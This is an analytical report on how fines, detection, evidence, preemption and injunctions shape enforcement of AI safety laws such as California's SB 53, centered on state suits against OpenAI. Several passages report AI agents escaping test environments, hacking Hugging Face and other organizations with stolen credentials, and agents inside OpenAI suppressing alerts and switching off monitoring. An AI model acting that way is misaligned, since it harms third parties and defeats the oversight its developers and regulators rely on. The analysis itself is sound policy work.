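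The six centers averaged 8 late pickups a week each before the fine and about 16 while it applied. They abolished the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but the average in the last four weeks was almost 19. In the comparison group, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

A low chance of detection cannot explain this, since the teachers saw every late parent. Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents information. The contracts had not specified a consequence for lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared something unpleasant, such as losing the child's place. Once the center announced a small fine, parents concluded that this was the worst it would do, and they still believed this after the fine was removed. The researchers do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

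The evidence for this finding is weaker than its fame suggests. *Is a Fine Still a Price*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, described the same situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. In the initial results, people expected to be late less when there was a fine, and there was no sign of the shift in moral attitudes that many readers had inferred from the original study. This does not refute the Haifa study, which recorded what parents did, not what they predicted. But the Haifa result rests on six daycare centers in one part of the city, and neither study involved companies.

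The most useful part of the study for AI is its explanation. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety promises did not know whether it would face lawsuits, public anger or much stricter legislation. A company could read the published maximum fine of $1 million as the state's price for the same behavior. That would be a mistake if the state also used its other powers. California's suit against OpenAI, which asks for a court order under older statutes, gives developers reason to think they could face worse than the fine.

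### Certainty and severity

In the simple condition above, catching more offenders deters as well as punishing them more harshly. A company that looks only at averages would treat a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine and a 50 percent chance of a $2 million fine alike, because both have an expected cost of $1 million. Many people who study punishment, however, believe that catching more offenders deters better.

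Becker's fuller version accounts for attitudes to risk. For people who like risk, raising the chance of conviction deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage, because a small chance of a heavy penalty troubles them less. The reverse is true for people who dislike risk. Becker cites two analyses of seven serious crimes, using data from American states, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. He inferred that the offenders, on balance, liked risk.

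Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply this idea to AI. Citing a 2013 review of deterrence research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, they write that the certainty of punishment matters "far more" than its severity. They infer that governments may get more from investing in monitoring and detection than from raising penalties. They also favor publicizing enforcement, because it makes other companies think they are more likely to be punished.

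Findings about crime may not carry over to corporations. A burglar may act on impulse and give little thought to a sentence years away, whereas a large company has lawyers who estimate its liability before it acts. If investors and directors dislike large losses, Becker's reasoning implies that the severity of a penalty should matter more to the company than to the burglar. But the managers who decide to release a model do not pay the fine themselves and may have left by the time a court imposes it, so a quick and likely penalty could influence them more than a huge but delayed one.

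Even if certainty does matter more, it cannot make up for a very low cap. In the early-release example, raising the chance of payment from 10 to 100 percent under SB 53 would raise the expected penalty for one violation from $100,000 to $1 million, and the company would still be $47 million better off. Under the AI Act, raising the chance of a maximum fine from 1 to 5 percent would raise the expected penalty from $15 million to $75 million, which is more than the company would gain by releasing early. Curl and Rozenshtein's advice to invest in detection therefore fits Europe better than California, unless being caught harms a developer in some way besides the fine.

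### Losses besides the fine

Defenders of small fines argue that it does. A developer that breaks a safety law may lose customers, investors and later lawsuits, and these losses belong on the same side of the calculation as the penalty. If L is their total and q is the chance that they occur, the condition becomes

p × F + q × L > G

The chance of exposure may well be higher than the chance of a fine, since a journalist or a watchdog can expose a breach without proving it in court. With a 50 percent chance of exposure and no fine, an L above $96 million would deter the early release in the example. That is only about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue. The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that such losses follow a breach is weak.

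Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that companies in a concentrated industry have more reputation at stake, which makes enforcement more effective. There are few frontier developers and the press watches them closely, so a breach is likely to be exposed. It is less clear how much exposure would hurt them. After the Midas Project's accusation in February, OpenAI released more models, and Gizmodo cites a forecast that would still have the company's revenue doubling in a year. This gives no sign that an alleged breach drives away large numbers of customers, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI disputed the accusation and might have grown faster without it.

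Investors can punish companies quickly. When The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users, the shares of its partners fell within days: Oracle by 7.7 percent, CoreWeave by 7.4 percent and SoftBank by 10 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. But that news concerned growth, not a broken law. A $1 million fine gives shareholders no reason to value a company much lower unless the breach suggests that something worse is coming, such as a court order that takes its best model off the market. Investors are therefore likely to add to the punishment only when the legal remedy is already serious.

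A stock listing could make developers more sensitive to legal trouble, at least for a time. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic was making final preparations to sell shares to the public and that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027. A company about to list has to describe its legal troubles to prospective investors. If investors valued a developer at $1 trillion, a 0.1% fall would cost its owners $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum penalty under SB 53. Nobody has yet shown that a safety breach would cause such a fall.

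Contracts offer a more direct route. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model can require the developer to comply with safety laws and reserve the right to leave if it does not. Losing one customer worth $50 million a year would cost a developer as much as 50 maximum penalties. But to use such a clause, the customer would usually have to prove a breach. Nolan reports that in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI denied any violation and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. A customer would have had little proof to rely on. An official finding of a violation could supply that proof, so it might matter more to customers than the fine that came with it.

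A state's case can also help people who sue for damages, because proving that a company broke a safety rule may uncover documents and testimony that help them prove negligence. The mesh litigation gives an idea of the possible scale. Patients brought more than 100,000 product lawsuits over the health risks at issue in California's case, according to *JNJ Loses Appeal of Massive California Pelvic Mesh Judgment* (Akre, 2022). Even at $10,000 each, those lawsuits would have cost more than three times the state's penalty. California's victory may not have caused any of them, and the comparison with AI is imperfect because mesh injured many identifiable people. A developer that skips a test may injure nobody for years, and until it does, no one has damages to claim.

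## How a violation is found, proved and contested

A developer pays a fine only if someone notices the breach, an enforcer pursues it and obtains proof, a judge agrees that the conduct was illegal, and the law survives any challenge. The chance of a fine is the product of the chances at these five steps, so it can be low even when no single step is very unlikely. Suppose half of all breaches come to light, and enforcers pursue half of those. Suppose also that they find enough evidence in 60 percent of the cases they pursue, that they persuade a judge in 70 percent of the cases with enough evidence, and that the law has a 90 percent chance of surviving any challenge. A violator then has about a 9 percent chance of paying a fine.

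These figures are invented because there are too few cases to estimate real ones. With numbers like these, detection affects the chance of paying much more than legal doubt does. Detecting 90 percent of breaches would raise that chance to 17 percent, while removing all doubt about the law would raise it only to 10.5 percent.

### Where the evidence comes from

A published safety framework shows an enforcer what a company promised, but not whether it kept those promises. The transparency report that accompanies a new model is more useful, because a reader can compare it with the framework. A company can make this comparison harder by writing its promises vaguely. SB 53 also lets it redact trade secrets and details whose publication would weaken its security.

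Incident reports may cover events that no outsider has seen, but they can be very short. SB 53 requires four things, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* by LawAI, a legal research institute: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. The company does not have to update the report, and the Office of Emergency Services has no power under the act to demand a technical investigation. Large developers also send the office summaries of internal risk, but these cover only the assessments they choose to carry out, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

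The reporting duty also applies only to incidents involving a frontier model. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether OpenAI trained the internal model chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face with enough computing power to make it a frontier model. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the attack even under a broader definition of an incident.

In Europe, OpenAI did report that attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. But it did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public code registry, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

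LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written for finished AI systems and was not adapted when rules for the underlying models were added. The definition includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the act applies to a model that its developer has never put on the European market. A company accused of failing to report could raise any of these points in its defense.

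Employees may know of a breach long before anyone else, but they can be fired for revealing it. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One confirmed having been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information" and broken its policies.

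SB 53 might not help employees in that position, because it protects those who raise concerns with the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not with an outside evaluator. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

Victims can be better witnesses because the developer does not control their records. According to Duball, OpenAI said in a 30 September update that it had notified 100 outside organizations. Its models had bypassed their security controls, possibly disrupted their services or otherwise harmed them. Those organizations may have logs of what the models did. A reckless test that harms nobody leaves evidence only with the developer, so an enforcer is less likely to hear of it.

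A subpoena can reach internal messages and test records that the other sources miss. Alabama addressed its August subpoena to OpenAI's foundation and several related companies, and defined the recipient to include their employees, officers and board members (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena calls for OpenAI to document its safety protocols and the behavior of its models, according to a CNN report carried by KION. A company can still answer narrowly, redact documents or object. The state then has to negotiate or ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and either takes time.

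A company that cooperates fully still cannot hand over records it never made. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain those models through written instructions. This monitoring can fail. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

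### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation was the first public test of SB 53, which had taken effect about five weeks earlier. The group relied on documents OpenAI had published and did not need a leak or a subpoena.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan reports that the framework requires special safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before the release.

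OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The two sides also disagreed about the model's abilities. OpenAI said indirect tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

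The attorney general would have needed to win only one of these points to show a breach. If the framework required safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, the model's autonomy was irrelevant. If it required them only for autonomous models, the state would have had to show that this model was autonomous, which OpenAI itself had no reliable way to test. OpenAI had written the rule, chosen the tests and appointed the experts who interpreted the results.

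A judge might interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. But courts are reluctant to penalize anyone for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. SB 53 does not specify which approach a judge should take with a safety framework. The law does excuse misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception could protect a company that wrongly claimed to have followed its framework, but it would not excuse the failure to follow it.

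OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons, as the act allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed. This freedom seriously weakens enforcement. A company can withdraw an inconvenient promise before breaking it, so the state is more likely to catch careless companies than those that plan ahead.

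The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. When it sued OpenAI nine months later, the case concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the complaint's heading cited the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Midas Project's accusation shows that outsiders can spot a possible breach within days, but it is much weaker evidence that a penalty will follow.

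### The investigation of OpenAI

Hugging Face and OpenAI had both acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, so the state had less doubt about what had happened. It was harder to determine what OpenAI had known and done beforehand.

In its notice of the September subpoena, the California Attorney General's office dated the announcement of the formal investigation to August, while Duball and Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, both date it to September. The office also said in the notice that it was monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law. Bonta said developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models did not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing.

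The state sued about seven weeks after serving the subpoena. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

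OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

These steps and OpenAI's claim of constructive engagement do not directly contradict the state's main complaint, because a company can publish a great deal about some incidents and still withhold details of others. Without those details, an admission of 80 failures is hard to use in court. To prove a violation, the state may need to know what the agents did each time, what OpenAI had promised about such tests and when its staff noticed. The allegation of obstruction is so far only the state's account, and a judge could decide that some of its requests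 were too broad.

If OpenAI did withhold information, that did not prevent a lawsuit. The state used the alleged refusal as part of its case and can now ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents. Withholding evidence may still help a company by delaying a sanction or limiting what the state can prove. It works best against an enforcer that lacks the staff to keep demanding the evidence.

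### Staff, money and expertise

In 2025, California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, estimated the cost of building that capacity under SB 69, a bill that would have required it to establish an AI program. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the department expected to need 28 staff, costing $3.8 million in the first financial year and $7 million a year after that. The money would also have paid outside consultants to train the staff and advise them on AI. The department said it could not carry out the bill without new funding. LegiScan's *CA SB69* shows that an Assembly committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, a month before California enacted SB 53.

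The attorney general went ahead with a program anyway. In February 2026, Bonta said the office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The article does not give the program's size. The full program proposed in 2025 would have cost less per year than OpenAI takes in during an hour and a quarter, at its late-November rate. Seven maximum penalties under SB 53, each for a single violation, would match one year's cost.

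The same office has moved quickly when the evidence was public. In January it sent a cease-and-desist letter to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexualized images of real people that its chatbot Grok was producing. To assess a failed safety test, by contrast, an investigator needs access to records and the expertise to understand them, so a small office has a reason to choose simpler cases.

New York's attorney general set up an AI unit in November 2026 to protect residents' safety and privacy, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026). The RAISE Act's penalties take effect about six weeks later, so the unit will exist before the first violations can occur. It will also have to cover AI harms well beyond those caused by the few companies subject to the act.

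States can make up for small teams by investigating jointly, which lets them share documents and specialists. In June, New York served a subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). American enforcers may also learn of incidents from Europe, because the AI Act lets regulators there share incident reports with them, as LawAI points out. A shortage of staff therefore does little to protect a company after a notorious attack, though it matters more for an ordinary breach that no victim reports.

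### Free speech and trade secrets

A developer can also argue that a state has no right to demand the information. The leading case, xAI v. Bonta, concerns a different California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

xAI sued shortly before the law took effect. Its trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. A trade secret can count as property, and it loses its value once competitors can read it. xAI also argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the law was too vague.

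In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically qualify as trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too generally and abstractly. A company with a more specific complaint might do better.

According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. The judge treated the required summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to satisfy.

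The judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief there in July in support of greater transparency (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that the case could still set a precedent that invalidates or weakens transparency laws across the country.

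The Ninth Circuit gave both sides some encouragement in a November ruling on climate disclosures. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change.

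By analogy, SB 53's incident reports may be safer than its risk assessments, because an incident report contains mostly facts about the company's own operations, while a catastrophic-risk assessment contains predictions and judgments. The analogy is loose, because climate risk affects companies in every industry, while a frontier developer describes the dangers of its own product. The trade-secret argument is also weaker against SB 53, because the law allows redactions.

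If a court struck down the duty to publish frameworks, the duty to follow them might survive as a rule about conduct. But watchdogs would lose the text they need to detect a breach, and the attorney general would have to subpoena it. For now, the free-speech and trade-secret arguments probably reduce the chance of a sanction only slightly, since the one ruling on an AI transparency law in California went against the developer. A loss for the state on appeal would strengthen those arguments for many companies at once.

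### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI and automated decisions. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says that he was among those who urged lawmakers to remove the ban, and that they rejected it that July.

The Trump administration then looked for other ways to override state AI laws. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, published a notice suggesting it might use its own authority to do so. Twenty-four attorneys general opposed the idea in a letter that December, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.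 An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law is invalid.

Companies can bring such challenges themselves. In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general to stop enforcement of the state's AI Act. Simpson says only that the suit alleges constitutional violations, which may not include preemption.

The safety commitments that the White House and major developers agreed to in September 2026 are nonbinding, so they do not displace state law either. They include more internal oversight and independent audits. Duball reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who helped conceive the commitments, called them "a start" and left open the possibility of binding rules. If Congress made the commitments law, it could also bar states from enforcing their own versions.

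A federal preemption statute would damage state enforcement more than any of the other obstacles. Hidden evidence or an ambiguous framework may let one company avoid a penalty, but Congress could end penalties under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act all at once. Even the prospect of preemption weakens these laws somewhat, because a developer that expects Congress to act has a reason to prolong a case.

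The effect on California's suit against OpenAI would depend on the wording. The ban that failed in 2025 concerned laws that address AI, while the Unfair Competition Law applies to all businesses, so under a similar ban the state could argue that its suit should continue. OpenAI could reply that a court order about how to test AI models regulates AI, whichever statute the state uses to obtain it.

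## Court orders to change conduct or stop a model

The penalty clauses of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws do not let an attorney general ask for an injunction. States that want one have turned to older laws against deceptive business practices and public nuisances. At least ten states sued OpenAI under such laws in 2026: Florida in June, eight others on a single day in October, and California in November. Four nonprofits also sued OpenAI and four of its competitors. By early December, no judge appeared to have ruled on any of the orders these plaintiffs requested.

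### How an enforcer gets an order

An enforcer first needs a law that the developer has broken and that allows a court to order a remedy. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits a very wide range of business conduct and lets a judge order a company to stop it. The state can also cite the law before suing. In January, California demanded that xAI stop producing sexualized images of real people, citing the Unfair Competition Law and more specific statutes, and gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Such a letter does not bind the company, but it shows the company what the state might ask a judge to order.

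A full case can take years, so an enforcer may ask for a preliminary injunction to limit the harm in the meantime. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for one in his case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He sued them on 1 June for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims. He also asked for damages, disgorgement of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

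On 28 September, 17 weeks later, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order. It would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The motion uses OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models the week before, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026).

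A federal judge can grant a preliminary injunction only if the party seeking it shows that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order serves the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money cannot make up for it. Perez cites the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, which held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough.

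State courts have their own tests. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm that each side would suffer. If a statute provides for an injunction and a public body shows that it will probably win, they generally presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave harm, and the judge then compares the harm to each side. A developer could probably show grave harm from an order to stop training models, but is unlikely to show it from an order to monitor its test agents around the clock.

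If the judge grants an order, its wording can determine whether later conduct violates it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, which a federal judge blocked with an injunction. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees. But an appeals court reversed the decision, Perez explains, because the injunction covered only the first moratorium.

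A developer could exploit a narrow order in the same way. If a court only barred OpenAI from repeating its July test, the company could run a slightly different one. An order to "test models safely" would be too vague to enforce, because nobody could tell in advance what it allowed. A workable order might forbid any test of a model's hacking ability unless the test environment has no route to the open internet, staff monitor alerts at all hours, and an outside expert has approved the setup.

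The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction without waiting for the trial. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order that requires a company to take new steps, but an order that only forbids something usually stays in force. An appeal might therefore suspend, for months, an order to hire outside monitors but leave a ban on certain tests in force. Judges look at the effect of an order as well as its phrasing, so the state could not always avoid a suspension by rewriting a requirement as a ban.

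### People v. OpenAI

California's suit, filed on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI misled the public. The California Attorney General alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests, but deliberately removed safeguards from the models and missed signs that its agents had escaped. To prove this, the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records.

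The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. The state says the tests endanger anyone who relies on the internet, because the agents can attack computers anywhere. The complaint describes further attacks discovered since July on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records. Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from such experiments.

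The state could still be relying on SB 53 in the case, even though the complaint's heading does not mention it. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can use it to enforce another law, known as the predicate, which does not have to appear in the heading.

The allegation closest to a breach of SB 53 is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of its published safety framework, the failure would violate SB 53. That law does not provide for injunctions, but a court could then issue one under the Unfair Competition Law. If the policies were not part of the framework, the failure could still help the state show that OpenAI's public assurances were false.

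The state wants a court to order abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other relief. Boone reports that the relief sought includes giving up any profits from the allegedly risky practices. The penalties would be $2,500 per proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

The judge could order abatement without calculating what each victim lost. In this case, abatement might mean rebuilding the test environment, tracking down agents still running on other organizations' computers, or paying for those organizations to check their systems. An injunction could also set rules for future tests.

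It would be harder to calculate how much profit OpenAI should surrender. The test that led to the July attack earned nothing directly, so the state would have to connect OpenAI's practices to its sales, perhaps by showing that weak monitoring let the company release a product sooner. In the earlier example, a week's head start was worth about $48 million, equal to 19,200 penalties of $2,500. But OpenAI is not yet profitable overall, so it could argue that it has no profits to surrender. The state would probably reply that the court should look at the gains from particular products.

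OpenAI's reply may matter more to the injunction than to the penalties. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards since July and published independent reports, and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. A judge who believed OpenAI had fixed its testing would have less reason to order changes, though the company could still owe penalties for what it did before.

The state can point to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. It can also argue that OpenAI can drop voluntary safeguards whenever they become inconvenient, but would need a judge's permission to drop court-ordered ones. The claim that other labs have the same problem is a weak defense to deception, but it might persuade a judge that an order against one company would do little to protect the public.

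The state may also not yet know what order to ask for. It accuses OpenAI of obstructing its efforts to "determine appropriate fixes". If that is true, the state may need the company's records before it can draft an order precise enough to enforce.

### Why older laws reach further

The older laws cover unfair or dangerous conduct in general, not only breaches of the duties in SB 53. They can cover the July attack even though it killed nobody, and they apply to developers and models of any size. Florida has used its general laws to sue a chief executive personally.

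But a broad law gives a judge less guidance. A judge deciding whether a developer broke its safety framework can compare the developer's conduct with a written promise. In a nuisance case, the judge has to decide how much danger is unreasonable and what a careful laboratory would have done. Both sides will have expert witnesses, and there are few established standards for testing AI agents safely.

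Judges may also hesitate to extend an old law to new situations. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a form of trespass did not cover unwanted electronic messages that neither damaged a computer nor impaired its functioning. By contrast, Boone reports that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The ruling does not defeat California's case, because it concerned a different claim, but it suggests the state will have to show specific harm and not just unauthorized access.

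OpenAI could also argue that California's legislature deliberately left injunctions out of SB 53, after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that included them, and that a court should not restore them through a general statute. This argument has some force as policy but is weaker as law. Leaving a remedy out of one statute does not normally remove it from others, and California courts usually allow claims under the Unfair Competition Law unless another law bars the suit or permits the conduct.

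### Broader suits and bigger obstacles

The eight states that sued on 14 October began with a narrower complaint about ChatGPT but may seek a broader order than California. They are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they accuse OpenAI of marketing its products as safe while speeding up safety testing and failing to protect minors. They want penalties, data deletion, and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds specific safeguards.

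Each state sued separately in its own courts, hoping to try its case before a local jury, so the claims vary with state law. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, and claims under a children's privacy law. Montana accuses OpenAI of collecting minors' data and precise locations without consent. Iowa emphasizes harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties. Arizona also claims that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacks from consumers, which is closer to California's claim.

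These states have an important advantage because they can show a judge identifiable people and what ChatGPT told them. Zweifel-Keegan lists chat logs and whistleblower accounts among the evidence. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model.

The evidence about children supports some orders better than others. If a judge finds that OpenAI misled parents, age checks and clearer warnings would address the violation, but a ban on hacking tests would not. To justify that ban, the states need to prove the claims about test environments. Uthmeier faces the same problem in Florida, where he has asked for an order to stop OpenAI from building new models in a suit about young people and violence.

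Separate suits could also lead to conflicting orders. OpenAI develops its models for the whole country, so an order from an Idaho judge to halt testing would affect users and employees everywhere. The company could argue that Idaho has no right to regulate tests in California. Idaho has a better answer if the tests attack computers there or if OpenAI deceived Idahoans, but a judge might still limit the order to how the company sells ChatGPT in the state.

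The Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. They want a court order blocking further development of the companies' most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

Supporters of a ban on developing better models cite recent incidents among their evidence. AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. These are real failures of control, but the harm was small compared with how drastic a ban would be. The case for a ban depends on much larger harms that have not happened.

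The nonprofits quote the companies' leaders to show that those harms are plausible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic also told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. These statements make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

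These statements prove less about the law, because a company can admit that its industry is dangerous without admitting that any particular practice is unlawful. Amodei's estimate concerns the future of AI generally, not what would happen if this court refused an injunction. Even if it did address the effect of a refusal, a 25 percent chance might not satisfy the federal requirement of probable harm, although the possible harm is enormous. The nonprofits sued in state court, where a judge has more room to weigh the size of a harm against its likelihood.

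Using these warnings as evidence could discourage companies from issuing them. A developer that expects plaintiffs to quote its risk assessments may write blander ones, which would weaken transparency laws like SB 53. This effect is limited because SB 53 penalizes large developers for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and companies that sell shares must describe serious risks to investors.

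As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits also have to show under the Unfair Competition Law that they lost money or property because of the companies' practices. An attorney general would not have to show this. The companies will probably challenge the nonprofits' claim of loss before the court considers the question of danger.

If a court stopped only OpenAI, its competitors could overtake it and run the same risks. Suing five companies together could lead to an order against all of them, which would reduce that problem, although developers outside the case could continue. The nonprofits can also point out that industry leaders have called for a slower pace. Perez recounts that in September Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints for new capabilities, and that his counterparts at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea within hours. But these leaders would help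 design that plan, so supporting it is very different from accepting a ban.

The judge would also have to define a "more capable" model. A limit on computing power would miss improvements from better training methods, and a limit based on test scores would require agreement on which tests to use. A developer could also improve a product by giving an existing model better tools, without training a new one.

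| Plaintiff | Order sought | What it has to prove | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safer practices, abatement and surrender of profits | OpenAI misled the public, acted unlawfully or unfairly, or endangered the public | Drafting precise terms; OpenAI's claim to have improved |
| Florida | No new models without outside guardrails; no ChatGPT for minors | Deception, negligence or a public nuisance, among other claims | Connecting harm to young people with a ban on new models |
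| Eight states | Data deletion and a possible halt to advanced testing | Mostly deceptive or unfair practices under each state's law | Connecting consumer harm with testing; effects outside the state |
| Four nonprofits | No further development of the most advanced models at five companies | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices, and their own loss of money or property | Harm that has not happened yet; a very broad order |

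Of the four suits, California's looks the most likely to change how OpenAI tests its models. It concerns that testing directly, and a judge could grant much of what the state wants without cutting off anyone's access to ChatGPT.

### What makes a company obey

An injunction's force depends on the penalty for violating it. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty of up to $6,000 a day is trivial for OpenAI. Contempt can bring much heavier penalties, depending on the court. A federal contempt fine that started at $1 million and doubled every day would reach $256 million on the ninth day, almost twice OpenAI's daily revenue.

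California's state courts have weaker tools for enforcing their orders. Section 1218 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure generally limits a contempt fine to $1,000 for each act. A judge can also jail a person for up to five days, or longer if the person can do what the order requires but refuses. The threat of jail might influence an executive more than a fine the company would pay, but a judge would probably be reluctant to jail anyone in a dispute about technical safeguards.

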